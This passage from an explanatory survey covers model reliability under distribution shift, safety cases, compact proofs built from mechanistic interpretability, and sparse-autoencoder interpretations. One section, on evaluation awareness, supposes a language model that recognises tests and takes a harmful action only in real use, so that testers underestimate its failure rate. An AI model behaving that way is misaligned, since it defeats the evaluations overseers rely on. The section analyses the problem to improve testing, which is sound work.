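Two studies from January 2026 found that more accurate models can also do worse on other measures of quality. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* followed one model through training. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when a model gives more probability to the correct output. On familiar data, it tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident in its wrong answers.

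These exceptions are compatible with the straight lines. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, whereas D'Amour and colleagues held accuracy almost constant and looked at what still varied. A line can describe the broad trend without helping a developer choose between two networks with the same test accuracy.

A line is also hard to use as a guarantee, because drawing it usually requires labelled examples from the new distribution. People who have these can test their own network on them directly. Without them, people must assume that the next shift will resemble the ones that produced lines in the past. The hospital experiment shows that this assumption can fail after an ordinary change of equipment.

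### A robust network and an unstable one with the same record

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* that sometimes no amount of data from the training distribution is enough to distinguish a reliable network from an unreliable one. They constructed pairs of networks with the same architecture and no errors on any training or test example. One network in each pair keeps its answer when an input changes slightly, but for nearly half the inputs, almost any slight change alters the other network's answer.

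Their construction uses a cube in $n$ dimensions. Half of the examples have label 1 and lie on the cube's corners, and the rest have label 0 and lie well outside it. The unstable network outputs 1 inside the cube and on its surface, and 0 elsewhere, so every example with label 1 lies on its decision boundary. The robust network uses a slightly larger cube, so the same examples lie inside its boundary with some margin. Both networks correctly classify every example the distribution can produce.

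In two dimensions, the cube is a square. A small random step from a corner stays inside the square only if it goes inwards along both axes, which happens a quarter of the time. In $n$ dimensions, the chance is $1/2^n$. With 20 inputs, the unstable network changes its answer for all but about one in a million small random steps. These altered inputs have probability zero under the training distribution, so the test score does not reflect them.

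The two networks have identical weights and differ only in the constants added in the first layer. Bastounis and colleagues show that this difference can be as small as we like, partly because multiplying all the first-layer numbers by a small factor shrinks the difference without changing either network's answers. Still, penalties that keep weights small, a common way to encourage stable networks, cannot be relied on to favour the robust one.

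The theorem shows that the unstable network exists, but not that training would find it. It also leaves out networks with sigmoid units, and real data are unlikely to sit exactly on a decision boundary. A verifier that examined a small region around each corner would distinguish the two networks at once, and so would a test with slightly altered copies of the examples. Both methods use information beyond the score, namely that small changes should not alter the label.

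Certificates can also miss instability. According to another part of the theorem, a network can be robust around every training and test example and still be unstable in regions that the samples missed. If such regions make up one in 2,000 of all inputs, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them and that a verifier certifies every example in it. A large sample limits the danger because the missed regions are unlikely to be common, but ruling out very rare failures takes far more data.

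### Language models and tests that they can recognise

A retina classifier will be used on photographs from particular clinics, but a general-purpose language model has no known distribution of use. People bring it essays, contracts and code in proportions that change whenever new customers arrive or the developer connects a new tool. When the model acts as an agent, its actions also affect its later inputs, so a new version changes the input distribution. A guarantee based on a sample of last month's conversations covers only last month's distribution.

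*Available Guardrails* (2026), a September preprint, measures the effect of an outdated sample in a simpler text task. The system answers a request only if it is confident enough, and its certificate covers precision, the share of its answers that are right. In one experiment, precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, from 6.25% in the original evaluation data. Adjusting for the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, the correction could not be worked out from the inputs. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of such shifts at 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks.

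Language models may also be able to tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Cues might include an invented company, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed in plain view. If a model's behaviour depends on such cues, it follows a switching rule in which the "pixel" is whether the input looks like a test. This could happen without any plan to deceive, if training rewarded caution in scenarios like these and taught the model little about other scenarios.

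Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of real tasks. It identifies 90% of test versions as tests and never takes the action in those. Testers would then see the action in about 0.1% of tests. In 1,000 tests, they would expect one failure instead of ten, and they would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asking it which are which. The result doesn't establish whether the model behaves differently when tested, because a model that recognises every test might behave the same way in both settings, and one that classifies the transcripts badly might still respond to cues it does not report. A more direct experiment changes only the suspected cues, for example by replacing the invented company with a real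 one, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. This is the same method as recolouring the corner pixel, and it has the same limitation.

### What a safety case can take from a test record

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Older industries often attach target failure rates to such arguments. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared these targets with the error rates of image classifiers at the time. Aviation standards allow about one failure in 1,000 hours for the least critical systems and one in a billion hours for the most critical. The classifiers failed on more than one image in a hundred. A classifier processing ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the weakest aviation target.

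Tests alone can hardly establish rates as low as these. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one failure in a billion hours takes about 340,000 years of operation without one. As Lohn notes, engineers can instead combine several less reliable parts, provided that the parts fail independently. Two independent monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. If they shared a tenth of their misses, as networks trained on the same data may, they would both miss one in 10,000.

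A developer whose safety case for a language model relies on tests has to argue that the test inputs represent the model's use, and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. The tests must also be run on the exact model in use. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress test results apply to the trained network that was tested, and not to its architecture or training method in general. If a developer retrains a model, even if only the random seed changes, the old results do not establish how the new model behaves.

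Restricting a system's use can make its safety case easier to establish. The car industry's standard considers how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver can control it, so a fairly unreliable component may be acceptable if a person can step in. Similarly, if a language model has no access to a bank account, its safety case doesn't need to cover how it would handle the money. Lohn points out that human control becomes less available as automation increases. The safety case for an agent that works unattended with broad access has to depend much more on how the model itself will behave in untested situations.

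## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, and proofs from its mechanism

Verification programs prove properties of a network from its weights, without an explanation of how the network solves its task, and they succeed only for very small networks or very small regions of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation would make the proof shorter. They trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, worked out how the transformers do it, and used that explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs.

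Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the total. The models have about 8,300 weights each, and on average they are right on 99.92% of all sequences. A computer can measure a model's exact accuracy by running it on every sequence in a minute or two. This task therefore doesn't need a clever proof, but the researchers could compare each proof's result with the exact accuracy.

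### How attention works in these models

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are mostly words and pieces of words and here are the numbers from 0 to 63. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of 32 numbers learned in training, and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. An attention head then combines information from the four positions. From the vectors at position $i$ and at the last position, it computes an attention score $s_i$. It converts the four scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

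$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}}.$$

Each position also supplies a vector $v_i$ with one number for each of the 64 possible answers. The model adds these up according to the attention weights,

$$\text{answer scores} = w_1v_1+w_2v_2+w_3v_3+w_4v_4+u,$$

where $u$ is a further contribution that depends only on the last position. The answer with the highest score is the model's output.

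This formula has three parts. The QK circuit, named for the "query" and "key" weight matrices, produces the attention scores, so it determines which tokens the model attends to. The OV circuit, named for "output" and "value", produces the vectors $v_i$, so it determines what an attended token adds to the answer scores. The direct path bypasses attention and produces $u$. The models studied here have one layer, one attention head and no MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of non-linear units). Language models stack many layers and alternate attention with MLPs.

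### The mechanism

The QK circuit gives larger tokens higher attention scores, almost regardless of the last token or the order of the sequence. Increasing a token by 1 raises its score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 48, the 50 gets about 92% of the attention and the 48 gets nearly all the rest.

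The OV circuit copies the attended token. Full attention to a token raises its answer score about 22 points above the average for the other answers, so in this example 50 leads 48 by about 18 points. Copying is unreliable for tokens up to about 6, but such a token is the right answer only if all four tokens are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

Sequences with a close runner-up are harder. If the tokens are one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only 53% of the attention, and by the same averages its lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. The direct path has little effect on most sequences, but its entries are typically about 2.5 points in size, so it could reverse that lead.

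Experiments support this description. For example, when the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%. But an approximately correct description does not establish a limit on how often the real model errs, so a proof must also account for everything the description leaves out.

### A proof as a computation on the weights

Each proof consists of a computation and an argument. The computation takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument, which the researchers wrote by hand, shows that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If a model had learned a different mechanism, the computation would therefore return a low number rather than a false guarantee. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the computation and does not include the time people spend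 studying the model.

Running the model on every sequence by brute force gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. However, each extra position multiplies the number of sequences by 64.

Shorter computations handle many sequences at once. If some part of the model varies within a group of sequences, the computation gives that part the worst value it could have, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose that for some largest token, attention and copying give the right answer a lead of 8 points, and the direct path takes away between 0 and 6 points depending on the last token. The computation subtracts 6 for the whole group instead of checking each possible last token. This leaves a lead of 2, so all of these sequences pass. If the lead had started at 5, the computation would have counted all of them as errors, even if the model gets most of them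 right.

The first shortcut comes from the way attention averages its inputs. Take the sequence 50, 12, 7, 48 and one wrong answer, say 48. Multiply the lead of 50 over 48 by $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}$. This is a positive number, so the sign of the lead does not change, and the result is a sum with a separate term for each token. That sum lies exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 12, 12, 48 and 50, 7, 7, 48. If the lead is positive in both of those sequences, it must also be positive in the original one. (This leaves out the small effects of position, for which the proof assumes the worst order.)

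The computation therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different tokens, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3$ (about 262,000) combinations, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

The sub-cubic proofs use more of the mechanism. A token far below the largest gets almost no attention, whatever its exact value, so the computation can treat all such tokens as one case. It counts a sequence as an error if any token is close to the largest but not equal to it. This saves computation but greatly lowers the accuracy the proofs can guarantee. If "far below" meant at least 5 lower, for instance, only 77% of sequences would have no token in between.

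Accuracy also falls when the computation combines worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose two parts of the model both depend on the largest token. The first adds 10 points to the lead when that token is small and 0 when it is large, and the second does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. The researchers reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared token from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

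### What each proof costs and what it guarantees

The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. These are the average results for six of them:

| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average effect | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
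| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude worst case for the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further cuts in computation weaken the guarantee much more. The strategy in the last row avoids working out the direct path in full by keeping the path's strongest patterns and applying a general worst-case formula to the remainder. Its guarantee covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A better formula for the remainder raises the same strategy's guarantee to 63.3%.

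The bound also depends on how well the abstraction fits the model. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, and they tend to give better bounds for models whose scores are closer to that pattern. Even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, though, this closeness explains only about 41% of the variation in bounds between models.

The saving is much larger for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% on average. For five and ten numbers, it guaranteed 94.1% and 91.4%. This is the study's best evidence that understanding a mechanism can make a proof feasible where exhaustive checking is not.

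### What the proof gives after a shift

The cubic proof guarantees at least 95.31% accuracy when all sequences are equally likely, so the error is at most 4.69%. If no sequence becomes more than twice as likely, the density-ratio bound limits the error to 9.4%. Above a ratio of about 21, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. For the sub-cubic proof, this happens at a ratio of about 3.4.

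An ordinary test set does better by this measure, so the average alone gives little reason to prefer the proof. A model with the average error rate of 0.08% would make about eight mistakes on 10,000 random sequences. An exact calculation, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when mistakes are rare, then shows with 95% confidence that the model's error is below about 0.15%, and therefore below 0.3% when the ratio is 2.

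The results for individual groups of sequences are more useful. The computation either certifies the model's answers for a group or fails to, however likely the group is. So we can replace the uniform distribution with any other distribution over the same sequences and add up the results with new weights. For example, if every sequence in use ends in 63, each is 64 times as likely as before, and the density-ratio bound is vacuous. But we can restrict the computation to these sequences and get a bound for them.

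Gross and colleagues warn that such a bound may be poor if the new distribution is far from uniform, because the proof may have used too little computation on the sequences that are now common. At worst, every input in use belongs to a group that the proof did not certify, and the guaranteed accuracy is zero. Even then, the proof identifies in advance which inputs lack a guarantee, which an average test score cannot do.

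The method can cover every distribution over these sequences because people can list all valid inputs and the correct answer has a formula. If a model had trained only on sequences that end in an even number, the same computation would still give a valid bound for sequences that end in an odd number, since it compares the model's answers with the true maximum. Gross and colleagues did not try this, as they drew their training sequences from the whole range. By contrast, nobody has a formula for the correct label of a cat or dog image with a yellow corner pixel.

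### Errors that cancel for no known reason

The main obstacle to shorter proofs, and probably to proofs about larger models, is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The shortest possible proof would have to take the main pattern from each matrix and bound the effect of the remainders, without multiplying the matrices out. In the trained models the remainders look almost random, and their effects on the scores nearly cancel. The proof has to show that they cancel, but nobody knows why they do.

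A simplified example shows how far the worst case can exceed the typical case. Suppose that every entry in the four remainders is 1 or −1 at random. Each entry in their product is then a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms, each 1 or −1. Its typical size is $\sqrt{32{,}768} \approx 181$, but the worst case is 32,768, which is 181 times as large. If the vectors had 4,096 numbers instead of 32, the worst case would be about 262,000 times the typical size. The gap also grows with each additional matrix.

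In the actual models, this method gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. The researchers suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, studying the network for longer would not reveal one.

In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan (2025) asked why a proof could not simply multiply the matrices out. Gross agreed that this takes relatively little computation, even in large networks. But if there are non-linear units between the matrices, the proof must cover all the ways those units might interact, which takes about as much work as running the model on every input.

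Gross described two possible remedies. If the noise has no function, further training might suppress it until a worst-case bound becomes tolerable. But some of what acts as noise in one circuit comes from another circuit that does useful work, so training cannot remove it. That kind would need a systematic arrangement that is easy to check. For example, random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, but confirming this for a given collection means comparing every pair, unless the vectors were chosen according to a rule. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in a product and drawing a statistical conclusion about the rest. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out what bounds it would give. A more radical option is to estimate the effect of the noise heuristically instead of strictly proving a bound on it.

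### Modular addition and the non-linear layer

The models that find the largest number have no MLP, the part of a transformer that is hardest to describe briefly. Linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single matrix, so ten take no more numbers to describe than one. Layers with ReLUs between them don't merge this way.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer with such a layer. It adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder after division by 59. Its attention is fixed, so the essential computation happens in a layer of 512 ReLUs. Earlier researchers had found that these models represent numbers as angles on a circle, but they had to try every input to confirm what the ReLU layer does.

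Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the sum over the neurons approximates the integral.

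This explanation leads to an error bound that can be computed without checking every input. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to the top of each narrow rectangle. The widths of the rectangles therefore limit the error for all inputs at once. For the four frequencies in the main model, the bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%.

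The bound is non-vacuous, but it is at least ten times too large. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. The researchers do not know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently, and structureless error poses much the same difficulty. Their bound also covers only the non-linear part of this calculation and does not guarantee the whole model's accuracy. When they trained 150 more models, the explanation fitted many of them but not all. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires.

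### A proof that exposed gaps in an explanation

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects, such as "swap the first two" and "move the last to the front", and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier groups of researchers had studied such networks and disagreed about the algorithm they use.

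Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combines elements of the first two. Their proof program builds an idealised network that follows this explanation exactly. Relabelling the inputs to the idealised network only relabels its answer, so one run is enough to check it on all 14,400 inputs. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. For example, if the correct answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network, and the difference between the two networks can change that lead by at most 6, the correct answer still leads in the real network.

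All 100 networks the researchers trained were almost perfectly accurate, but the guaranteed accuracy averaged only 50.4%. It was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. For the 55% of networks where they found no such deviation, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

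One of the two earlier explanations gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Its proponents had supported it with interventions, altering parts of a network and observing how its behaviour changed. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. So an intervention can seem to support a false explanation. A good proof bound is much stronger evidence because it accounts for everything the explanation omits, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation, since the people who wrote the proof may have assumed a worse case than necessary.

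For this reason, compact proofs have become partly a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because they measure both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. Gross told Filan that his project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became an attempt to measure understanding because proofs were so hard to get.

### Whether success on toy tasks transfers

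Filan objected that modular addition and rearrangements come from the mathematics of symmetry, so it is unsurprising that networks trained on them have symmetries that shorten a proof. Language has no such neat structure, and he asked what further papers on toy problems could teach.

Gross gave two answers. First, the routine part of the work does transfer. The calculations for bounding the difference between two matrices, which he had thought might be specific to finding the largest number, also worked unchanged for modular addition and for rearrangements. Second, symmetry here includes more than rotations and reflections. A network that generalises must ignore some differences between inputs and treat other differences alike. For example, synonyms in a sentence should have similar effects, so a proof might handle them as one case.

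Results on three small tasks support the first answer. The second was still a hope in March 2025, when the project meant to test it on language models had been running for about four weeks.

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale. They argue that proving things about a network is difficult because understanding it is difficult, so better interpretability would lead to better proofs. Such hopes assume that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) identify this assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider it a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

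We think compact proofs need a further assumption. In the models that find the largest of four numbers, researchers understood the algorithm well, but the shortest proofs were still vacuous because of the noise around it. Even if people understood every algorithm in a language model, a proof would also need a way to show, without much computation, that everything else in the model has little effect.

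### An attempt to automate the proofs

Previously, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which came out of the project Gross had described to Filan, tries to avoid this with a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about its network. A crosscoder is a separately trained tool that describes a network's internal values at many layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

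The recipe first assumes that the features describe the network perfectly and calculates the loss that would follow. It then limits the error in this assumption, one layer at a time:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the upper bound on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and $\tau_l$ is the new error the layer adds. As in the sensitivity bound for ordinary deep networks, the factors $K_l$ multiply from layer to layer, so $\varepsilon_l$ can be far larger than the real error.

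Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes short English stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total strength of the features there. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in describing the network, and to 92% with a 25% increase.

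The resulting bounds were non-vacuous for individual MLP layers but vacuous for the full model, and the paper states that the procedure is not yet practical for large models. As of June 2026, the method had scaled from networks with thousands of weights to one with tens of millions, but without a meaningful guarantee for the whole network. The researchers consider their measure of interaction between features the more important result.

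A non-vacuous bound from this recipe would also cover less than the earlier proofs did. The proof for the largest of four numbers covers all valid sequences, whereas a proof from a crosscoder includes the features of every example in one data set and bounds the loss only on that data set. After a distribution shift, somebody would have to collect new examples, run them through the model and crosscoder, and compute a new bound.

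*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a more modest aim. It takes an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and certifies that it holds for every input within a bounded neighbourhood of that one. The certificate needs no labels or data from deployment. But it covers only inputs close to one already examined, and the certified fact about attention may hold even when the model's answer is wrong.

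## Interpretable stand-ins for language models under changed inputs

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, so some researchers instead try to find the internal parts that produce a behaviour, check that these are the right parts, and detect or repair any reliance on the wrong ones before deployment. For example, engineers might discover that a medical-scan classifier bases its diagnosis on neurons that respond to a hospital's stamp, and remove this dependence before other hospitals use the classifier. *Certified Circuits* lists debugging, auditing for bias and targeted editing among the potential benefits of such work.

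Activation patching is a common way to find which parts of a network are responsible for its output. It copies an internal value from one run of the network into another to see how the output changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate it in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* on a transformer that classifies sounds. They reran the network on a recording of rain that it had classified correctly, but replaced the output of its first MLP with the value from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third MLP instead also changed the answer, so the test identified three different MLPs.

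This experiment shows what those MLPs do for two recordings, but the plan needs descriptions that also hold for inputs nobody has examined. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of mechanistic interpretability.

### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction of a network is a simpler algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network, such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. For example, an algorithm could add three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ using two variables, $S=a+b$ and $Y=S+c$. If a network contains a neuron with the value $h=2(a+b)$ and outputs $h/2+c$, the translation $\tau(h)=h/2$ converts the neuron's value to $S$.

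To test this correspondence, we run the network on one input, $x$, but overwrite the neuron with its value from another input, $x'$. We also run the algorithm on $x$, with $S$ set to the translated value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on a set of inputs $D$ if $\tau(h(x))=S(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ and

$$N\big(x;\,h\leftarrow h(x')\big)=A\big(x;\,S\leftarrow \tau(h(x'))\big)\quad\text{for all } x,x'\in D,$$

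where $N$ is the network's output and $A$ is the algorithm's. For $x=(1,2,3)$ and $x'=(4,5,7)$, the neuron's new value is 18, so the network outputs $9+3=12$. The algorithm, with $S$ set to 9, also outputs 12.

This test can distinguish networks that give the same answer for every input. Another network might add $b$ and $c$ first and then $a$. Overwriting its intermediate value with the one from $x'$ gives $1+12=13$, so the algorithm that starts with $a+b$ does not describe it.

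Researchers usually test a random sample of pairs and report the share that agree. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this measure does not fully implement causal abstraction. A full implementation would also have to account for every state of the network and justify whatever the description leaves out.

Agreement on $D$ does not guarantee agreement outside it. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so the network could contain an extra ReLU that becomes active only when $a+b$ exceeds 18 and cancels the excess. Every pair of inputs made of digits would still pass the test. But for the input $(20,5,1)$, the abstraction predicts 26 and the network would output 19.

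In 2023, Friedman and colleagues showed that a simplified model can match a network on the distribution used to derive it but diverge from the network on other inputs. *Certified Circuits* cites their result as a warning about illusions in interpretability.

### Many descriptions of one network

Several incompatible descriptions may fit a network even on the inputs that researchers have tested. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute the "exclusive or" of two bits. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits, and 85 of these computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed about 536 different assignments of logic gates to its units on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

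They also worked in the other direction, choosing two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might run. They found 159 mappings that passed the overwriting test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Two algorithms can compete when they always give the same answer but calculate different things along the way. For example, "exclusive or" can be calculated as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

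The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These networks are tiny compared with language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but think somebody would have to show why.

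Having several descriptions of a network matters most when they disagree about new inputs. Suppose one description is that a network outputs 1 if the sum of its two inputs is between 0.5 and 1.5, and another is that it outputs 1 if the inputs differ by more than 0.5. Both are correct whenever the inputs are 0s and 1s. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum rule predicts 0 and the difference rule predicts 1. We could check which prediction is right by running the network, which requires no label, but we would have to think of trying such an input.

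### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so researchers often train a second network to describe its internal values. A language model stores its work on each token in a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every attention layer and MLP adds its output to this list. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once. If $x$ is the original list, the autoencoder computes

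$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Wz,$$

where $E$ and $W$ are tables of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned constants, $z$ contains the strengths of the features and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\beta\sum_i z_i.$$

The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the sum, weighted by a constant $\beta$, penalises the use of many or strong features.

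Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and a model uses the direction $(1,0)$ for "river", $(0,1)$ for "money" and $(0.71,0.71)$ for "law". The values $(0.71,0.71)$ could mean "law" at strength 1, or "river" and "money" at strength 0.71 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but "law" has a penalty of 1 and the pair has a penalty of 1.42, so training favours "law". This reading is sensible if rivers and money rarely occur together, but it is wrong for an unusual text about both.

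A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP with a layer of sparse features. The crosscoders used in some compact proofs extend the idea to many layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call all such tools interpretable replacement networks. An autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, has 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers. At layer 6, about 74 of these features are active on average.

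Researchers usually label each feature by having another language model summarise the texts that activate it. Ladner and Althoff cite two reasons for caution. Autoencoders trained on models with random weights get label scores about as good as those trained on real models, and two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Cirillo and colleagues add that an autoencoder may have no feature for the concept someone wants to examine.

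### Features on text with typing errors

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how the features change on unfamiliar text, using a model of 25 million weights that processes text letter by letter. They trained the model and its autoencoders only on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain practically no typing errors. They then put one wrong letter into a growing share of the words. With an error in every word, nearly 30% more features became active at layer 6.

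Performance also fell in models that had read much of the internet. Errors in 5% of the words of a multiple-choice knowledge test reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of errors. (Both models are now old, so current ones may cope better.)

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the damaged text. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the small model's autoencoders had never processed typing errors either. Some of the extra features may therefore reflect the autoencoders' failure to describe unfamiliar values.

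They combine the two warning signs, poor reconstruction and surprising features, in a score:

$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error in training and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. Rarer features get larger weights, about 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples and 2.2 for one active on 10%. In the small model, the average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had errors. The score also helped select training data, as fine-tuning on the highest-scoring 30% of damaged texts gave a final loss over 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring 10%.

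Suresh and colleagues tried to make Llama more robust to transcription errors. They trained it to answer questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed badly, and adjusted it so that its features on each garbled passage moved towards the typical features on clean passages. The share of exactly correct answers on garbled passages rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, close to the original model's 60.0% on clean passages. But the adjusted model also improved on clean passages, to 67.9%, so the gap between clean and garbled passages shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to have come from something other than resistance to bad transcription, such as practice with this kind of passage. All these results are measurements on particular data sets, and none comes with a guarantee.

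### A certified limit on the stand-in's error

Ladner and Althoff obtained what they believe are the first formal guarantees for this kind of interpretation in language models. They first asked how much the strongest features can change when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. For each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they chose an ambiguous word and reworded the text before it. The mildest change replaced a single word with a synonym. They recorded the model's internal values at the chosen word for every such variant, then drew a box around them from the lowest to the highest value of each number.

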